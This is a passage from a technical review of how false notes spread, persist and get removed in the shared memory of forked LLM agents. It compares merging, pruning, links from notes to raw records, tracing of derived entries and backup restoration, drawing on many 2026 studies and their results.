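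On questions that require several facts, stores merged in this way returned more of the relevant facts than a simple union did, and took up about 11% less space. In a separate test, the software wrongly merged 1.3% of the pairs. It keeps both sides of a contradiction without determining which is true.

Volkov, Li and Luo (2026) report in *StateFuse* that keeping both conflicting entries is safer than letting the newest overwrite the other. In a simulated task where agents could check disputed facts before acting, they always succeeded with methods that kept contradictions visible. With a method that reduced each contradiction to a single answer, they succeeded 60% of the time and made confident mistakes the other 40%. Visible contradictions did not make agents better at answering questions, though. On 282 questions from an existing test, all the main methods scored 97.5%, largely because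 the latest entry was usually correct. When the software declined to settle close conflicts, accuracy fell to 64.9%.

Merging can also bring back a deleted note. If the operator deletes the rule about 02:20 from Fork A but not from Fork B, a union of their stores contains it again. StateFuse addresses this by storing the retraction as its own entry. The retraction can apply to every claim with the same content, including copies that arrive later from another store. It would probably miss a false note that an agent had reworded too freely for the software to match.

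Some notes from separate forks contradict each other because they are true in different places. If Fork A works with a server that accepts at most 50 MB and Fork B with one that accepts 200 MB, their notes about upload limits conflict only if the merge drops the servers' names. MemCo keeps such details in local memory. For example, the location of a kettle stays with the agent that found it, while filling a kettle before heating it can become a general rule.

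### How one fork's error reaches all the others

A merge can give every later fork an error that only one fork had. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for deciding which claims to admit to a memory that teams of six agents shared for six rounds. When the memory contained a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, a model answering from the memory repeated the belief 97% to 99% of the time.

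Copies make such beliefs look better supported than they are. When an agent reads a claim in the shared memory and stores it again in its own words, the claim seems to have two sources. Nobody can tell a copy from independent support without a record of where each memory came from, and *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists the loss of this information among the main ways that shared memory fails.

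Li and colleagues tested a rule that removed near-duplicates and then required each claim to have two separate sources. It admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones, depending on the model. The rule missed some reworded copies, and many true claims had only one source. Merging forks has the same problem, because a useful discovery by one fork is missing from all the others, just like a new error. A merge that keeps only what several forks agree on therefore loses much of what they have learned.

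The most successful rule admitted uncontradicted claims from sources labelled as authoritative. It reduced false answers to between 6% and 9%, compared with 22% to 47% for the other rules under which the model still answered questions. But it also admitted false claims when their source had the label. An operator could use the rule for a supplier's official documentation, but most of what forks learn from their own work has no such source.

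Agents can also persuade one another of things that never happened. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that all 13 models it tested, which are now old, made more errors under the influence of a group. GPT-5 switched to the group's false version 31% of the time in the short term but under 2% in the long term, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku and some others kept the false memories. If an agent writes a short-lived false belief into its store, a successor may inherit the belief after the parent would have dropped it.

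Sharing notes can also narrow what agents try. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, warn that agents with common notes may follow whichever agent is ahead and agree too early. Their system avoids merging by using one persistent agent that sends out temporary workers. Forks that all follow the same notes also stop producing the varied evidence that could expose a false note.

All forks that start from a merged store inherit any error the merge missed, so comparing them later won't reveal it. Simulations by Takeuchi and colleagues suggest keeping lines separate and letting them exchange individual entries, rather than repeatedly replacing them all with one merged store. A separate line may still have the correct version of a note that the others have lost. However, the operator then has to maintain more stores, and the longer they stay apart, the more disagreements someone has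 to check.

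## Pruning, raw records and restored backups

Merging can't remove an error that every fork inherited, but the operator can delete suspect entries, check them against the raw records they came from, or restore an older copy of the store.

### What a filter removes

If a memory store holds 100 notes, 10 of them false, one pass of a filter that deletes 80% of false notes and 10% of true ones removes 8 false notes and 9 true ones. This leaves 81 true notes and 2 false ones. The share of false notes falls from 10% to 2.4%, but more than half of the deleted notes are true.

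Pruning helps only if the total gain from deleting false notes exceeds the total loss from deleting true ones. Going by the small AppWorld test in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, deleting a false note raises scores by 3 points on the tasks the note covers, while deleting a true one lowers them by 17.

A second pass does worse, deleting 8 more true notes to remove one or two false ones. This filter deletes more true notes than false ones whenever fewer than one note in nine is false. Ghimire and Damian estimated an error rate of 2.2% for file locations in instruction files. If a store's notes had the same error rate, the filter would delete between five and six true notes for every false one.

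Over many generations, the result of pruning depends on whether the filter makes new mistakes each time or repeats its old ones. Suppose that in each generation the agent adds nine true notes and one false one, and the operator then prunes the store.

| After 50 generations | True notes | False notes |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 540 | 60 |
| Filter makes new mistakes each time | 81 | 0.25 |
| Filter repeats its mistakes | 486 | 12 |

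A filter that errs at random can catch a false note it missed in an earlier generation, so the load stays below one. But it can also delete true notes at each pruning, so they last for only about ten prunings and the store stops growing. A filter with fixed blind spots never catches the false notes it missed the first time. The load then rises by one every five generations, so pruning slows the ratchet without stopping it. A model that judges notes with the same instructions every time is probably closer to this second case.

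In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) measured how each kind of mistake affects accuracy. Three models answered questions from about ten stored facts at a time, and software deleted the facts labelled out of date before the model saw them. Deletion raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points when the labels were perfect and lowered it by about 18 points when about half of them were wrong.

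Vinayaka then introduced one kind of mistake at a time, at a rate of 20%. Claude Haiku 4.5 still gained 18 points from deletion when the software wrongly kept outdated facts, but only 5 when it wrongly deleted current ones. The questions depended on the deleted facts, so losing an average true note from a store would do less harm. Keeping every fact and labelling it also carried a risk, because wrong labels misled the model.

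Testing deletion before adopting it recovered most of the benefit. Vinayaka tried deletion on half the questions, then used it on the other half only where it had beaten keeping everything. This gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting. An operator of forked agents can do the same by comparing a fork that uses the pruned store with one that uses the original.

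Some designs also prune raw records. *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that groups its recent failures every ten tasks, writes a short rule for each group and deletes the records. Scores rose by 7.6 to 11.9 points in three settings, with about 30% less stored memory. But in one conversation where the agent often failed anyway, the software deleted 43% of the store and the agent ended 19.5 points below the baseline. The researchers attribute this to their assumption that any memory involved in a failure had caused it, which is wrong when the task is simply hard.

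Pruning may also make no difference while a store is small. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), a study of predicting an agent's next actions from past episodes, tried three rules for screening out weak or duplicate episodes in a store of a few hundred. Accuracy in ALFWorld went from 40.0% to 40.4%.

### Choosing what to store and what to delete

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for adding and deleting memory entries over long runs. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on network devices. The agents stored raw records, each containing a task and what the agent did. Before each new task, the software retrieved one to four records of similar tasks as examples. The agents started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, mostly on GPT-4o-mini,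 a model from 2024.

The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, correct or not. To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its stored paths with correct ones, and it immediately did better. When the agent stored everything it did, the gap between its results with its own records and with the corrected ones kept widening, because flawed paths led to more flawed paths, which it also stored. Errors can therefore spread from record to record even without notes. When the agent stored only good paths, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks it did slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones.

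The table gives each agent's success rate under different rules.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new record | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Records a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, minus records the model found unhelpful | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Only records of real successes | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
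| The same, minus records that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| The same, minus rarely used records too | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two agents and made no real difference for the third. Even crude screening helped the hospital agent. Its success rate more than doubled when it stored only the tasks that the model itself signalled it had finished.

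The rule for unhelpful records deleted any record that the software had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. With an accurate judge, which compared each output with the known answer as a stand-in for a human reviewer, the rule raised success for all three agents. Those results show roughly the best that screening could do. With a model as judge, the same rule lowered the network agent's success by 7.6 points, because the model sometimes deleted good records.

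Deleting records that an agent had hardly used over the last 200 or 300 tasks was much safer. With the accurate judge, it cut the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering the agent's success rate. This method saves space rather than removing errors, since a false record that the agent often retrieves will survive.

Later work supports the warning about weak judges. Asadolahi and colleagues found in 2026 that self-grading cancelled much of the possible gain from memory, even with newer models. However, the finding that agents copy what they retrieve does not hold equally for all kinds of memory. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested 13 models in 9 environments and found that agents consistently depend on raw records but often disregard or misread condensed experience. Notes that condense experience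 may therefore have less effect than raw records, whether they are correct or false.

The results also qualify the case for raw records. In the puzzle experiments of Zhang and colleagues, records worked better than notes, but they were records of solved puzzles. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, agents that kept every record without marking the failures got worse or did not improve. Keeping records is much safer if each one states whether the task really succeeded.

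### Linking each note to its record

An agent can keep both notes and records, and check the notes against the records. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built WikiTrace, in which every note links to both a summary and the full record of the run it came from. The agent sees all the notes at the start of a task and is instructed to open the record when a note lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another note, or when an action fails.

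The researchers tested it on household chores, science experiments, crafting, phone apps and customer service, with DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash as the model. Average scores were 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the notes alone and 90.2% with the links. The links raised the cost per task by 17%. In fewer tests with a second model, the links added 1.8 points instead of 3.2.

They also measured how often an agent with memory failed tasks that it usually solved without memory. It failed 6.5% of these tasks with notes alone and 4.5% with linked notes. But when they reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7%, because its runs vary. Both kinds of notes therefore prevented more of these failures than they caused.

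To find the failures that memory did cause, Lee and colleagues took 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without it. The runs came from five memory designs, including WikiTrace. A model compared each failed run with a successful one to find where they diverged.

| Cause of failure | All five designs | Notes alone | Linked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
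| The agent followed a false note | 70 | 15 | 7 |
| It applied a sound note where it didn't fit | 41 | 11 | 6 |
| It misread or misused a sound note | 45 | 2 | 6 |
| It followed a sound note but missed a better one | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| No link to memory | 171 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 355 | 62 | 46 |

Memory accounts for 52% of these failures, and false notes alone account for 20%. Deleting every false note would still leave most of the memory-related failures. Links halved the failures from false or misapplied notes, from 26 to 13, but had little effect on the others. The counts for individual designs are small, and they depend on a model's interpretation of the agents' reasoning.

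In one case, the task was to look at a vase under a desk lamp, which requires holding the vase while the lamp is on. A note from ExpeL, one of the other designs, stated that the vase could also stand beside the lamp. The agent left the vase on the desk, declared the task done, and failed it. The note was contradicted by one of its source records, in which a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns and the task ended only when the agent picked it up. ExpeL had added the false clause while editing its rules.

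Agents opened records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. In 43% of the runs where they opened one, the record changed their plan, most often by correcting a note. Links also made it safer to learn from failures. In the crafting test, agents with notes drawn only from failed runs failed 9.3% of the time on tasks they usually solved, and links reduced this to 7.1%.

WikiTrace's main limitation for a lineage is that its memory is read-only during a task. An agent that discovers a false note works around it but leaves it in the store, so each successor has to discover it again. In the earlier model, working around errors lowers the harm per error but doesn't raise *c*, the share of errors corrected. To raise *c*, the agent would have to write its corrections back to the store.

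The usefulness of links also depends on which records are in the store. The record from 14 March would cast doubt on the rule about 02:20, but if the price-list agent's store has only the 30 records of waiting, every link leads to a record that agrees with the rule. Designs that discard guidance after use avoid stored notes, but they too can draw only on the records they have.

### Finding a false note's descendants

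Deleting a false note leaves behind whatever agents derived from it. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation, and deleting an original message left its paraphrases and summaries in place. One widely used memory system also copied the text of deleted memories into a history table.

An operator can trace a false note's descendants if the software stores, with each entry an agent writes, the identifiers of the entries the agent used. To remove the note, the operator follows these links forward to everything derived from it, then to everything derived from those entries, until no new ones turn up. In the price-list example, the search leads from the rule about 02:20 to the 30 records made under its influence, and from them to the new note that Fork 2 wrote.

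*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if every message derived from the deleted material is also deleted. That standard suits privacy, the paper's subject, but it removes too much when the aim is to correct errors, because the 30 records are true and a derived note may have other support. An operator could instead keep the records, mark them as made under a withdrawn rule, and leave them out of consolidation.

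*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withdraws all the descendants of a changed or deleted source, then tries to rebuild them from evidence that is still valid. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected entries in use after a source changed. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design if the derivation records are complete. Rebuilding was less successful. On a test of tool use, the system restored 45% of the candidates when the researchers supplied a corrected source and 22% when they only deleted the source. On a test of long-running memory, it restored 5% after a deletion.

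When the researchers removed only 1% of the links from the records, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, and with 5% removed, 61.8% did. This is roughly what would happen if reaching each entry required an unbroken chain of 20 links, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ is about 18%. Chains probably get longer with each generation, so an old error would be harder to trace than a recent one.

Agents do not reliably record their sources. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that, when a belief is retracted, withdraws or repairs whatever was recorded as derived from it. In one set of cases, agents copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine systems failed every such case with all five models. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, copied the text without declaring where it came from, so there was no link to follow.

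The software could instead record every entry the agent had in view. But if the agent loads its whole store, as in WikiTrace, the software would record every note as a parent of everything the agent writes, and one false note would cast doubt on all later entries. Tracing can be precise only if the agent reads just a few entries per task.

Derivation records also help with ordinary pruning, because the maintainers in Chakrabarti's study could follow a link to the original failure and see why someone added an old instruction.

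### Restoring an older copy

Unlike a population of organisms, a lineage of agents can have backups. An operator can save the store after every generation and start a new fork from any saved copy. If the least-loaded class has been lost, a copy saved before the loss restores it exactly. Unlike the old DNA in the simulations by Takeuchi and colleagues, a file lasts as long as someone keeps it, and text takes up little storage.

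Suppose a lineage adds one error per generation and corrects none. A serious error enters in generation 5, and the operator notices it in generation 12. Restoring the copy from the end of generation 4 removes that error and, on average, seven others, including any that pruning would miss because nobody suspects them.

The restored store also lacks everything the lineage learned in those eight generations. If the agents repeat the work, they will add about eight new errors. The operator can avoid some of this by having the restored agent consolidate the saved raw records in one large batch, which did less damage than frequent updates in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. But the operator has to exclude records that the false note influenced, or the agent may regenerate it. Alternatively, someone can check the 400 newer notes (50 per generation) and carry over the sound ones.

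The operator also has to identify the last clean copy. Consolidation may have reworded the false note, so it is safer to start a fork from a saved copy and test it than to search for the note's wording. The operator could, for instance, ask the fork when it would upload a small file. If the error stayed in the store once it had entered, the operator can test the middle copy, discard the half that can't contain the last clean copy, and repeat. Six tests are enough for 50 copies. An error that shows up only as a slightly lower success rate requires far more testing, because the operator has to run many tasks on each copy tested.

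*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the whole store after every change and restores a version on request. Users can describe the version in ordinary language, such as the state before a certain update, but the system's first choice was right for only 20.5% of requests in one test and 33.4% in another. Restoring by version number avoids this problem.

Restoring still worked much better than asking a model to ignore what it had learned since. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, accuracy on questions about an earlier state was 53.8% after a restoration, compared with 0.8% when the researchers left the memory unchanged and told the model to answer as if it had gone back. But the system deletes all versions after the restored one, so restoring the wrong version destroys newer ones. An operator of forks can avoid this by starting the restored agent as a new branch.

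*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes rollback as the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and undoing effects outside the memory as rarer still. If the price-list agent has persuaded a supplier to send its files later, restoring the agent's memory won't undo the change to the supplier's schedule. Traces outside the memory can also bring an error back, such as the empty file that an agent in the AI Village had named after a contact list that never existed.

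Old copies contain old mistakes too. If the operator deleted a false note in generation 8, restoring generation 4 may bring it back, so the operator needs a separate list of deletions to reapply. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, Kumiho, that hides outdated entries from normal searches but never erases them. In the pruning example, hiding the notes instead of deleting them would keep the nine true ones recoverable.

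### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it removes | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening new entries | Errors before they enter | A judgement on every entry | The judge shares the agent's mistakes |
| Pruning | Entries that look false or unhelpful | True notes lost by mistake | The store is already fairly clean, or the judge is weak |
| Linking notes to records | The harm from some false or misapplied notes | Storage, and 17% more per task in WikiTrace | The record is missing or fits the false note |
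| Tracing descendants | Entries derived from a known error | A complete record of sources | Links are missing, or agents read too much at once |
| Restoring a copy | Every error since that copy | Everything learned since | Nobody notices the error, or it predates the oldest copy |

The remedies act on different parts of the earlier model. In that model, a lineage with *U* = 1 new error per generation, a correction rate of *c* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1 regenerated errors per existing error settles at 10 errors. Screening that blocks half of the new errors lowers this to 5, as does tracing that stops all regeneration. If agents with linked records write their corrections back and so double *c*, the load settles at 3.3. With all three remedies, it settles at 1.25.

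Restoring an error-free copy lowers the load to zero but doesn't change these rates. The load is back at 6.5 after ten generations and keeps rising towards 10. Restoring is therefore most useful after sudden damage, such as the consolidation that replaced 50 notes with one procedure. The operator can easily see which copy came before the damage, and loses only one generation's learning by restoring it.
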